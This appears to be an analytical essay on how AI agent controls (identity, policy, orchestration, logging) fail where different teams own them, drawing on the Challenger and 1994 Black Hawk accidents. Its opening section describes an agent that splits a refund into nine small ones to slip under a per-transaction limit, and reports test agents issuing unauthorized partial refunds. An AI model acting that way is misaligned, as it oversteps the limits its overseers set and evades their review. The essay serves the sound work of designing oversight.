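# Organizational seams as failure points in layered AI agent control systems

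## The four control layers around an AI agent and the teams that own them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, software carries it out (a database query, an email, a payment), and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. The loop lets the agent change course when a step fails, but it also means that nobody can list the agent's actions in advance.

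Organizations that deploy agents put controls around them, usually in several layers. The identity layer consists of the accounts, credentials and tokens that establish which agent is acting and on whose behalf. The policy layer consists of the rules, permissions and approvals that determine which actions the agent may take. The orchestration layer is the software that starts agents, gives them tasks and tools, and passes work between them. The logging layer records what agents did and includes the monitoring and alerts built on those records. These layers often belong to different teams, and sometimes to different companies. Harm can occur even when each layer works as its owner intended.

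Other writers divide the controls differently. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) divides them into evaluation, governance, orchestration and assurance. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), who sell such controls, list five functions in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, including finding unregistered agents. The advantage of dividing the controls into identity, policy, orchestration and logging is that it roughly matches how companies staff the work, and staffing determines who can see a problem and who can fix it.

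### What each layer does

The identity layer checks whether a running agent's credential, such as a key or a short-lived token, is genuine. If it is, the layer passes on the name of the account making the call, such as "support-refunds". It does not judge the call itself. The natural owner is the identity management team, which issues and cancels staff accounts. But in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, only 9 percent named that team as the main owner of agent identity and access. Security was named by 28 percent, development or engineering by 21 percent, and IT by 19 percent, while another 9 percent reported no clear owner. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures are a rough guide.

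The policy layer receives that name and the details of the proposed action, checks them against its rules, and returns a decision: allow, deny, or ask a person. A sample rule in *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets one named user process refunds below $500. Security or compliance teams typically own such rules, though rarely alone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, gives an illustrative division of duties in which senior leaders set the permitted uses, cybersecurity teams define baseline guardrails, and product teams build and test the agent. In one of the framework's case studies, a technology risk team at PwC Singapore advises on access rights and controls for a report-drafting system, while a separate unit called the AI Factory builds the guardrails.

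The orchestration layer takes a task, such as a customer's claim, and splits it into jobs. It gives the agent its instructions and tools, retries what fails, and decides when a job has finished. It also sends each proposed action to the policy layer and events to the logs. Koch and Wellbrock treat orchestration as the place where an organization can still apply its written obligations to an action before it takes effect, but only those obligations that software can judge from the facts available at that moment. An AI platform team usually owns this layer. *Platform Team vs Product Teams*, a chapter in Agent Axiom's online handbook, recommends that the platform team also own the policy framework and the log format, while product teams keep the workflows, prompts and policies specific to their product. The team that maintains the policy engine would therefore not write all the rules that run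 on it.

The logging layer collects records from the other three layers. Alert rules pick out the few that deserve a person's attention and send alerts to security operations, the team that watches for attacks and misuse. Investigators use the rest afterwards. Reid and colleagues class identity and logging together as "foundational controls" because other controls depend on them. Logging also depends on identity, since a log can identify an actor only as precisely as the identity layer did. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that when an agent works with a person's credential, every later log shows the person.

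### One claim, nine refunds

In a hypothetical example, a retailer lets its customer-service agent refund up to $200 per transaction. Managers chose the limit so that staff would review anything larger. When a customer claims $1,800 for a damaged delivery, the agent works out that a single refund would exceed the limit and issues nine refunds of $200 instead. The orchestration software runs each refund as a separate job, and all the retailer's support agents share one service account, which is a login for software rather than a person.

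| Team and layer | What the team saw | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Identity management (identity) | A valid credential, nine times | Any view of what the calls were for |
| Compliance (policy) | Nine requests, each within the $200 limit | The fact that all nine served one claim |
| AI platform (orchestration) | Nine jobs that finished without error | The reason for the limit |
| Security operations (logging) | Nine normal refunds from a busy account | The claim, and the agent behind the account |

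No system handled an $1,800 refund, so nobody saw one. The customer has the money even though no employee has looked at the claim, and each of the four teams could pass an audit of its own layer.

Each element of this story is common. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43 percent of respondents said their agents used shared or generic service accounts, and only 32 percent could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a human's. Per-transaction limits are just as common, and they have a known limitation. According to AWS's *Policy schema constraints*, a standard rule on its platform can examine only the input of the current call, so it can't take the first eight refunds into account when it checks the ninth. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, lists among the general hazards of tool use a series of individually permitted calls that together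 produce a result that is not permitted.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment close to the invented case. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, who work for a vendor of agent controls, gave agents a simulated request for a $1,200 refund under a limit of $500 per call. The agents should have refunded nothing and escalated the request. The limit held in all 60 trials across six models, but in nine trials the agent issued a single $500 refund that the customer had not agreed to accept as a substitute. Unlike the retailer's agent in the invented case, none of the agents went on to pay the full sum through repeated refunds. The experiment still shows that a limit can work while the procedure around it fails.

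The model was only partly at fault, because the control layers exist for the runs in which it chooses badly. Splitting the claim was poor judgment, and a better model might have escalated. All nine of those partial refunds came from two of the smaller models. But in a different setup of the same test, with a specialist agent in charge of refunds, Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two strongest models there, made the same mistake in four of its ten trials.

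### Seams, and how they fail

A seam is a place where one team's or company's control depends on a control owned by another. For example, compliance owns the retailer's $200 limit, but the limit's effect depends on how the platform team's software divides claims into transactions. A seam failure is harm that arises because the owners' assumptions, information or authority do not fit together, even if each layer meets its own specification. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a possible source of such failures: existing enterprise controls are each correct for the kind of user they were designed for, but agents are a different kind of user.

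A component fault is a defect inside one layer that its owner could have found and fixed alone. The AWS sample rule contains one. AWS sets the requirement at "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule's owner can find this with one test and fix it by adding one character.

The retailer's limit was a seam failure rather than just a component fault, because even a rule that capped the total would have depended on how the platform team defined a session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to add up the amounts an agent has moved within a time window and block the call that reaches a ceiling. When Stettler and colleagues had a gateway enforce the order of steps before a refund, premature refunds fell from nine in 30 trials to none. In that test, though, one piece of software held both the rules and the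 history, while at the retailer they sit with different teams. AWS warns that its running total covers a single session, and that the calling software supplies the session's identifier. If the platform team opens a new session for every job, the total restarts at zero nine times, and even a flawless cumulative rule from compliance would stop nothing until the platform team changed what counts as a session.

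More expressive rules narrow the gap but don't close it. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that checks each call against the sequence of earlier calls and results. For instance, it can require an agent to list last week's transactions first, and then send money only to a sender, and for an amount, on that list. Its designers accept that there is generally no policy that allows only appropriate sequences, because appropriateness can depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. Someone still has to make that judgment, and that person may be on another team.

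The owners on either side of a seam can be mismatched in three ways. The first is in their assumptions. Compliance assumed that one claim would produce one transaction, and the platform team assumed that the policy engine would block anything compliance objected to. Both assumptions were reasonable, but neither team had checked with the other. Such gaps are probably common, since 63 percent of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey agreed that teams in their organization describe AI agents inconsistently.

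Teams can have different information even when they agree on everything. The $1,800 figure was in the platform team's task record. The policy engine and security operations received only an amount and an account name, with no claim number to connect one refund to the next. The company had all the facts needed to detect the breach, but no single person or program had all of them.

An analyst in security operations who adds up the refunds after the fourth one may still lack the authority to stop the agent. Identity management owns the account, compliance owns the rule, and the platform team owns the running jobs. Disabling an agent's identity was among the most common ways of containing one in the survey (49 percent reported it), but at the retailer that would halt every other support agent on the shared account, which the analyst may have no right to do. In the same survey, 15 percent of respondents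 were unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named "accountability gaps" among the new risks of agents when it announced joint guidance with five partner agencies in May.

When a seam falls inside one organization, someone above both owners can overrule them. A chief operating officer, for example, can order the platform team to attach a claim number to every refund. If the retailer rents its agent from a vendor and a payment processor keeps the refund records, nobody can give that order, and the claim number passes between the companies only if a contract or product feature provides for it. IMDA advises organizations to set out such obligations in their contracts and to ask suppliers for a separate identity token for each agent and logs of tool calls. It also warns that third-party agents can be hard to observe and control.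 The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own systems by default, reasoning that each vendor has tested its agent there but perhaps not across platforms.

Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish between deployments in which one organization governs every agent, those in which several organizations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. Because these categories are based on who governs the agents, they can miss seams between the controls on a single agent. For example, Reid and colleagues count a company and the vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying one agent, under one organization's governance. The controls on that agent can still be split between the two companies, so even the simplest of the three settings can contain a seam between organizations.

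Three explanations for failures of this kind come from the study of earlier accidents. The first is tight coupling, in which one step triggers the next so fast, and with so little slack, that people cannot intervene. The trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012 are a test case. The second is structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure keeps people from knowing what others in it know, without anyone hiding it. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The third is boundary failure, which occurs where two controllers' areas meet or overlap and each assumes that the other is in charge. The 1994 shootdown of two US Black Hawk helicopters by American fighters may be an example.

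The explanations differ on what would have helped the retailer. If the problem was speed, an hour's pause between refunds would have given someone time to step in. If it was structural secrecy, the pause would have changed little, because no team would have learned anything new during it. If the problem lay at a boundary, making one team responsible for claim totals might have been enough.

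## The Challenger launch decision, 1986: information lost between levels of an organization

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in the right booster rocket had failed. The evening before, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had warned that the joint might not seal in the cold, but the NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard the warning. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, reissued in 2015) attributes the decision partly to structural secrecy: NASA followed the rules of its elaborate launch review system, and senior officials were still left uninformed.

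Much of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, which began questioning the participants within weeks of the accident.

### The joint and the reviews

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, sealed the joints between the cases with two rubber O-rings and relied on the second to hold if the first failed. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of a joint away from each other, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center that managed the boosters, objected to the design, but Thiokol did not expect serious trouble. In 1982 Marshall's management accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup and moved the joint into Criticality 1, NASA's category for parts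 whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. The Commission found that managers at both organizations still kept relying on the second ring.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. From the tenth flight, in early 1984, damage to the joints between the booster's case segments became common. The worst leakage past the first ring came in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F, colder than on any earlier launch. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it, which in a real launch it had to do in well under a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

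That summer Thiokol found that a ring in another joint, at the nozzle, had never sealed during an April flight. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which blocks further flights until someone solves the problem or justifies flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

Before each flight, NASA held readiness reviews at four levels. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Level III consisted of project managers at the NASA centers, including Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz. Level II was Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center in Texas. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch, and a Mission Management Team handled any issues that arose in the last 48 hours.

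### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. In a first call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol favored delaying the launch until at least noon. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, advised him to alert Aldrich.

A larger teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. It included 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, according to *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), an article that draws lessons from Challenger for wildfire crews. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes alone, muted the line and talked for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold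 Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then, by Boisjoly's account, a senior vice president asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers settled on a recommendation to launch, and one of them read it out when the line reopened. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss the booster recovery ships, as NASA's launch criteria required. Rough seas were holding the ships back, which put some of the boosters' parachutes at risk. Mulloy and Reinartz did not mention the O-rings, so Aldrich did not learn of the risk to the crew. Mulloy later told the Commission that the cold was "clearly a Level III issue," that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it, and that it broke no launch criterion.

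| Level | What people there knew | What they had not heard |
|---|---|---|
| IV: Thiokol | The cold-temperature tests and the engineers' objections | The launch constraint, according to their testimony |
| III: Mulloy and Reinartz | The constraint, Thiokol's first recommendation and its reversal | The argument during the muted half hour |
| II: Aldrich | That earlier flights had "acceptable" O-ring erosion | The constraint, the waivers and the teleconference |
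| I: Moore | The history of erosion, with advice that flying was safe | The constraint, the waivers and the teleconference |

The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation. He had good reason to say this after seven people had died, but Hardy had taken the same position during the call, when he said he would not overrule the contractor.

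### How the reports lost their content

Specialization can put a fact in front of someone who has no reason to think it important. On the morning of the launch, an ice crew took infrared readings of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The crew's job was to look for ice, and no launch criterion covered surface temperature, so the crew did not report the readings. Higher up, Johnson's safety engineers, who supported Aldrich's level, knew too little about Marshall's hardware to question what Marshall told them.

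Summaries also grew shorter as they moved up the organization. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol prepared a long analysis for the next flight's reviews. The Commission's appendix reproduces 26 charts from a briefing to Mulloy on February 8, 18 from the next board four days later, one from a Marshall board on February 14, and two from the Level I review on February 21. The two long versions included a warning that low temperature made leakage more likely. At Level I, Mulloy presented the risk as acceptable, and his charts did not mention temperature. The same thing happened over nine days in December 1985. The booster board heard about new erosion on December 2, Mulloy described it on December 4 as "within experience base," and on December 11 officials at the Level I review heard that the flight had no anomalies. An official who must approve an entire shuttle cannot study every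 chart about one joint, but the problem was that the people who decided what to leave out had already accepted the damage.

Each level also relied mainly on information from the level below. Aldrich's office should have learned of a recurring fault from its log of flight anomalies, but Marshall's booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly and so never entered it. A reviewer could see only what the team under review already considered a problem. Information about the launch constraint was lost in a similar way. In December 1985 Marshall's engineering director wanted old problem reports closed, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring reports although the work was unfinished. When the chairman asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the proposal, but that the staff who ran the tracking system closed the problem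 by mistake, so the constraint did not come up in Challenger's review.

NASA's safety staff could have provided a second view, but they had little independent access to the facts. Marshall's head of reliability and quality answered to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer had two people working on shuttle reliability and quality, one for a quarter of the working week and the other for a tenth. A 1983 rule change ended Level III's duty to report flight safety problems to Level II, and the Commission found that Marshall sent none of its monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 to Level II management. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference. Marshall's reliability office had the data on O-ring damage but had not assembled them, though its head, Wiley Bunn, told investigators that the trend "jumps off the page" once someone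 does.

### Secrecy, concealment and normalization

The information could have been lost without anyone hiding it. The Commission concluded that Moore was "obviously misled" but "not being intentionally deceived." Mulloy told the hearing that he had informed everyone about the O-rings, but the commissioners were disturbed to find that Challenger's review papers did not mention them. Mulloy said he had not told Aldrich because Aldrich did not need the information, whereas a person who conceals something usually knows that the other party would want it. Only Mulloy's word supports that explanation, but he had also recorded the launch constraint in Marshall's tracking system, which suggests he was not trying to hide it.

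Vaughan's better-known concept, the normalization of deviance, concerns how people interpret information they already have. In Vaughan's account, the booster engineers and managers expected no O-ring damage, found some, analyzed it and judged it acceptable, and that judgment became the starting point for the next. By mid-1985 gas was eroding rings on every flight, and the group took this as a sign that it understood the joint. Cold seemed a minor concern because they thought another such run of freezing nights in Florida was unlikely. Every step went through formal review, which distinguishes the process from practical drift, Scott Snook's term for the way local practice slowly departs from written rules.

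The two processes reinforced each other. Vaughan writes, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, that the group's commitment to its decisions cannot explain the normalization, and that structural secrecy helped the group's culture persist. Outsiders who might have challenged the group's acceptance of the damage saw too little of it.

They can also occur separately. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers gave NASA headquarters a full history of the erosion and said it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that history detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but the flights continued. Structural secrecy cannot explain that decision, because headquarters had the information. It also cannot explain an error on the night of the teleconference, when managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage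 and saw no pattern. Among all flights, there were three incidents of damage in 20 launches at 66°F or warmer, and damage on all four launches at 63°F or colder. Thiokol and Marshall had the records for all these flights, but nobody had made the comparison.

### Whether the structure excuses the managers

The Commission and Vaughan describe many of the same events but explain them differently. The Commission found failures of communication but also blamed managers. It criticized Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems rather than pass them on, and concluded that Thiokol's management, at Marshall's urging, reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan calls the launch a mistake, not misconduct. In her view, NASA had come to demand that people keep to the schedule, follow the procedures, and support any objection with numbers, and both managers and engineers were conforming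 to those demands.

Vaughan also disputes some of the facts, saying that some engineers favored launching, but the Commission called only opponents to testify, and that all but two agreed that Thiokol's analysis was flawed. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol had made a positive case for launching. Both could be right, since Boisjoly added that some colleagues had later expressed support for the decision. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan explained that the research started from documents of the time because hindsight would distort what people said afterwards. This is an advantage over the hearings, although documents seldom show why someone did not make a phone call.

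One objection is that this account excuses managers who overrode their engineers, and the hearings produced evidence for that objection. Lovingood advised Reinartz twice that evening to inform Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed under questioning that the decision not to was his. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, and Marshall did not. Organizational structure is hard to blame for all of this, since Reinartz had a way to reach Aldrich and a colleague was urging him to use it.

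Vaughan replies that the managers believed the launch was safe. If they had thought it unsafe, they could have waited for the afternoon launch window, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. The engineers who objected had for years recommended flying with damaged O-rings, and the managers followed every rule for launch decisions. The duty to report constraints came from separate rules, and the Commission itself found that NASA had scattered its reporting requirements across many documents, with little agreement about which applied. Vaughan also holds top administrators responsible for the goals and budgets that shaped decisions at lower levels.

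The reply convincingly answers the charge that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. It is a weaker defense of Reinartz, who needed only to believe that Aldrich would want to know about the engineers' objection to have reason to report it. His choice alone was enough to stop the objection because no safety officer was on the call and no other reporting line carried it to Aldrich. A more forthcoming manager might have delayed this launch, but under the same structure the next warning would still have depended on one person's judgment.

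### Columbia and the limits of reorganization

After the accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, as the Commission had recommended. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. A piece of foam insulation had made a hole in its left wing during launch, which let in hot gas. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recounts the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly defined it as an acceptable risk. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the damage. Managers refused, having concluded without adequate data that the wing would only need repair after landing.

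The new reporting line did not eliminate the problem, although one accident in 17 years is too little evidence to tell whether it made accidents rarer. Columbia resembles Challenger more closely in normalization than in structural secrecy. Aldrich had never heard of the teleconference, whereas Columbia's managers knew about the foam strike. They lacked evidence of the damage because the engineers who wanted to collect it needed approval from managers who saw no danger.

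The Board largely adopted Vaughan's explanation, but its report was not an independent test of that explanation, because Vaughan had joined its staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, largely wrote one chapter of the report. The history of foam strikes and the refused request do not depend on Vaughan's explanation.

### Signs to check for in other cases

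Structural secrecy leaves traces in records and testimony:

- Someone wrote down or voiced a specific warning before the harm, and a person with the power to act on it did not receive it. The date matters, because hindsight can turn almost any old memo into a warning.
- Successive versions of a report lose the detail that later proved important. An investigator can lay them side by side and find the handover where it went missing.
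- Whoever stopped the message had a reason that fitted the organization's ordinary practice, for instance that the matter was resolved or belonged to another level, and states it openly. Deleted or altered records point to concealment instead.
- Reviewers and safety staff could see only what the reviewed team chose to report.
- There was time to pass the message on. About twelve hours separated the end of the teleconference from the launch, and Mulloy and Reinartz spent a few minutes of them on the phone to Aldrich. Where events leave no such interval, tight coupling is the likelier explanation.

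## The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994: aircraft at the boundary between controllers

On April 14, 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS, an Air Force radar plane that directs other aircraft, was controlling both flights. Its crew knew the helicopters were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. Unlike the Challenger warning, which was lost on its way up through levels of management, this information only had to pass between units working side by side, and at some points between people in the same plane.

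An Air Force accident board reported within six weeks. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's General Accounting Office, drew on more than 160 interviews and found three flaws in the board's report. Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explained the shootdown through the behavior of individuals, groups and organizations. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002) treated it as a breakdown of control.

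### Two chains of command

After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. The coalition's air component, headquartered at Incirlik in Turkey, commanded the American fighters and the AWACS. A separate Army center commanded the Black Hawks, which flew almost daily from another Turkish base to Zakhu, a town just inside the no-fly zone. The air component also had tactical control of the helicopters, a limited authority to direct their movements. The only commander the two chains of command shared was the general in charge of the whole task force.

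According to the investigators' chronology in The Virginian-Pilot (1994), the helicopters left Zakhu at 10:54 a.m. for Irbil, a town deep in the zone, and at 11:11 flew into mountains, where the AWACS lost their signals. The F-15s entered the zone at about 11:20 to search for hostile aircraft, and two minutes later the lead pilot's radar showed a slow, low-flying contact. He queried it electronically, reported it twice to the AWACS, and flew past to identify it visually. He mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used, and both fighters fired about seven minutes after the first radar contact.

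### Six protections and their owners

The first protection was electronic identification. Each coalition aircraft carried a device that answered coded radio queries. The air component issued the codes and assumed that crews would set them correctly. One code, Mode I, had one setting for inside the zone and another for outside. The Black Hawks kept the outside setting when they entered the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had corrected them. The AWACS crew had little reason to correct them, because its software used the outside setting to mark the helicopters with an "H" on the senior director's screen.

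The accident board's president said the lead pilot received no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. GAO disagreed, citing an Air Force analysis that found he should have received a reply whatever the code, given the settings he described. A more secure mode gave a friendly reply for about a second and then none, and no investigation has established why. The lack of a reply did not prove that an aircraft was hostile, so the pilots had to rely on what they knew about who was flying.

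That information was supposed to come from the daily flight orders. The air component published the next day's orders each morning, but the Army center planned its helicopter flights around daily needs. Its daily reports lacked full flight details and came too late for the next day's orders, and there was no procedure for sending them to the air component. The orders listed "as required" instead of flight times for the Black Hawks. In practice, everyone relied on the AWACS to hear from the helicopters by radio and tell the fighters. A standing order kept other aircraft out of the zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopters were officially exempt, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots, who therefore expected to be the first aircraft in.

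Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, the task force commander, thought all the squadrons received the helicopters' schedule. He flew F-16s and had seen it in the F-16 pilots' briefings. Leveson and colleagues explain that the head of that squadron had made a special effort to get it because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron flew high and had not asked for it. Pilkington's mistake resembles the structural secrecy in the Challenger case, except that here there was no formal report on the matter for anyone to trim on its way up.

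The rules of engagement should have compensated for poor information by slowing engagements down. US European Command's peacetime rules, adapted for the operation, listed the steps a pilot had to complete before firing. The air component's standing orders also required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the command officer, who flew on the AWACS as the air commander's representative and could stop an attack. Commanders assumed that pilots would report and wait for an answer, but the F-15 pilots spoke only to the controllers. The command officer overheard them and took their silence toward him to mean that they had not yet decided to attack. He testified that he was considering whether Iraq had set a trap and had no idea the pilots would act so quickly. The accident board thought the pilots had reason to believe he was listening, so they could have taken his silence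 for consent.

The helicopter crews could have ended the confusion if they had heard the fighter pilots talking. The F-15s' radios switched frequency many times a second to defeat jamming, and the helicopters' radios could not follow. The air component had ordered F-15 pilots to stop switching frequencies when certain aircraft were in the zone, but its list of those aircraft omitted Black Hawks. The helicopters also stayed on the frequency meant for aircraft outside the zone. The operation's commander testified that this had been presented to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters had older radios. The measure would have worked only if someone had also changed the fighter pilots' instructions. Helicopter pilots testified that six months before the shootdown they had complained about fighters locking radar onto them and had said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter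 pilots. They got new radios after the shootdown.

These gaps left the AWACS crew as the only link between the two flights. One controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. A surveillance section identified unknown aircraft, and a senior director supervised the controllers. As crews usually did, the en route controller kept the helicopters instead of handing them over. He did not know that "Lima," the destination the helicopters gave by radio, meant Irbil, and he did not look it up. When the mountains hid the helicopters, the surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen at their last known position. The director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after a minute.

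The en route controller deleted the helicopters' symbol a minute after the F-15s entered the zone. The senior director later explained that the crew thought the helicopters had landed, and that commanders on the ground, who received the same display, would have seen a false position if the symbol had stayed. The crew was protecting the display's accuracy at the expense of the F-15 pilots, who needed to know that helicopters were somewhere in the zone. When the lead pilot reported his first contact, a controller answered "clean there," meaning he saw nothing. By the second report, the AWACS was again receiving the helicopters' friendly signals, but a controller replied only "hits there."

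The pilots were responsible for visual identification, but their training relied on photographs that the Army had supplied of its helicopters. The Army took the photographs from the ground, which is not the angle from which a fighter pilot sees a helicopter, and none showed a Black Hawk with the external fuel tanks that made it look like a Hind. The lead pilot passed the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side. Test pilots who later repeated the pass could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags on each one. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification and heard "tally two," which he took as a yes. The wingman later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

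### Boundary areas and overlap areas

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson borrows two terms from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat: boundary areas, where two separately controlled processes meet, and overlap areas, where two controllers influence the same thing or must cooperate to perform one function. Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely in these areas. He cited a steel-industry study in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred where activities overlapped, although such areas were a small share of the total. At one steelworks, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it.

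The Black Hawks operated at both a geographic and an organizational boundary. They usually flew near the edge of the no-fly zone, where the procedures for handling aircraft were unclear, and they answered to the Army in airspace that the Air Force ran. Their pilots thought the AWACS was tracking them. In an opinion that GAO reprinted, the accident board's president said that the AWACS controllers and the command officer did not regard the helicopters as an integral part of the air operation.

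Responsibility for unknown aircraft inside the zone overlapped between the surveillance section and the controllers. The surveillance section said it was responsible only for the area south of the 36th parallel, the zone's southern edge. The controllers said surveillance tracked unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported them. Aboard the AWACS, this overlap left a gap. When investigators asked the senior director who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, he replied "No one is responsible," according to Wikipedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. Witnesses who faced possible prosecution had reason to understate their duties, but their accounts conflict so much that the crew can hardly have had a shared understanding of who was responsible. Overlaps can also produce conflicting commands, as in 2002, when two aircraft collided over southern Germany after a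 cockpit warning system and a ground controller gave contradictory instructions.

Pilkington had the authority to settle the question but thought it was already settled. He often rode in the helicopters, and the AWACS seemed to him to be following them well. Until September 1991, one person had handled communication between the Army center and the air component, an arrangement that might have exposed the problem. When the mission changed, the position disappeared and nobody took over its duties. Leveson, again following Leplat, calls this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in the parts that depend on it.

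### Practical drift

Snook uses practical drift, the slow departure of practice from written rules, to explain how such gaps can grow while everything seems to be going well. The process has four stages. First, planners design rules for the worst case, in which units depend closely on one another. Second, the organization puts the rules into use, but the units rarely meet in everyday work, so the rules seem excessive. Third, each unit replaces the rules with habits that suit its own task. Fourth, the units come to depend on one another again, and each follows its own habits while expecting the others to follow the original rules.

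AWACS crews stopped handing over helicopters that would spend only a few minutes inside the zone, because doing so meant two extra exchanges for little benefit. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, which made local habits look safe. The accident board's legal adviser told GAO that reporting intercepts to the command officer "may not have been common practice" by the time of the shootdown, although the written order clearly required it.

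Drift explains less where there was no rule to depart from. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had ever established a procedure for handing over helicopters, so the crews improvised from their airplane procedures. The helicopters entered early under an official exemption rather than out of habit. Drift also cannot explain why Black Hawks were left off the radio list. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the helicopters had frequently flown as far as Irbil over the previous three years, which casts doubt on the idea that one unusual flight exposed an otherwise safe routine. If that is right, luck may have protected some of the earlier flights.

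Snook also attributes the missed handover partly to a failed computer terminal, which kept the two controllers from sitting side by side as usual. Leveson and colleagues object that the en route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat together. They accept that the controllers might have talked more if they had sat together, but see no guarantee that they would have discussed the Black Hawks.

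### Inadequate control or human error

In Leveson's model, accidents happen when an organization fails to enforce a safety constraint, here the rule that fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on procedures and a picture of the situation, and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. Control can fail in four ways: the controller gives no instruction, gives an unsafe one, gives one at the wrong time, or gives a sound one that nobody carries out.

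The shootdown includes several of these failures. No controller warned the fighters. The command officer was still thinking when the pilots fired, so any order from him would have come too late. The reporting rule was sound, but the pilots did not follow it. None of these failures required a broken part, and the equipment worked as intended apart from the unexplained identification replies. A search for the first failure in a chain of events would therefore miss much of the problem.

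A simpler explanation is that pilots and controllers made serious mistakes. An Air Force task force concluded that the AWACS crew failed to provide an accurate picture and that the pilots misidentified their target. GAO collected strong evidence for this explanation. The helicopters were flying slowly and threatened nobody, and the operation's mission director said the fighters had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and come back before the helicopters could leave the zone. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored another command officer's instruction to "knock off" an intercept of an Iraqi plane. The director of air operations then told the F-15 representative that the command officer's word was final. Pilkington thought rivalry had contributed to the pilots' haste, since F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later and might have made the kill instead.

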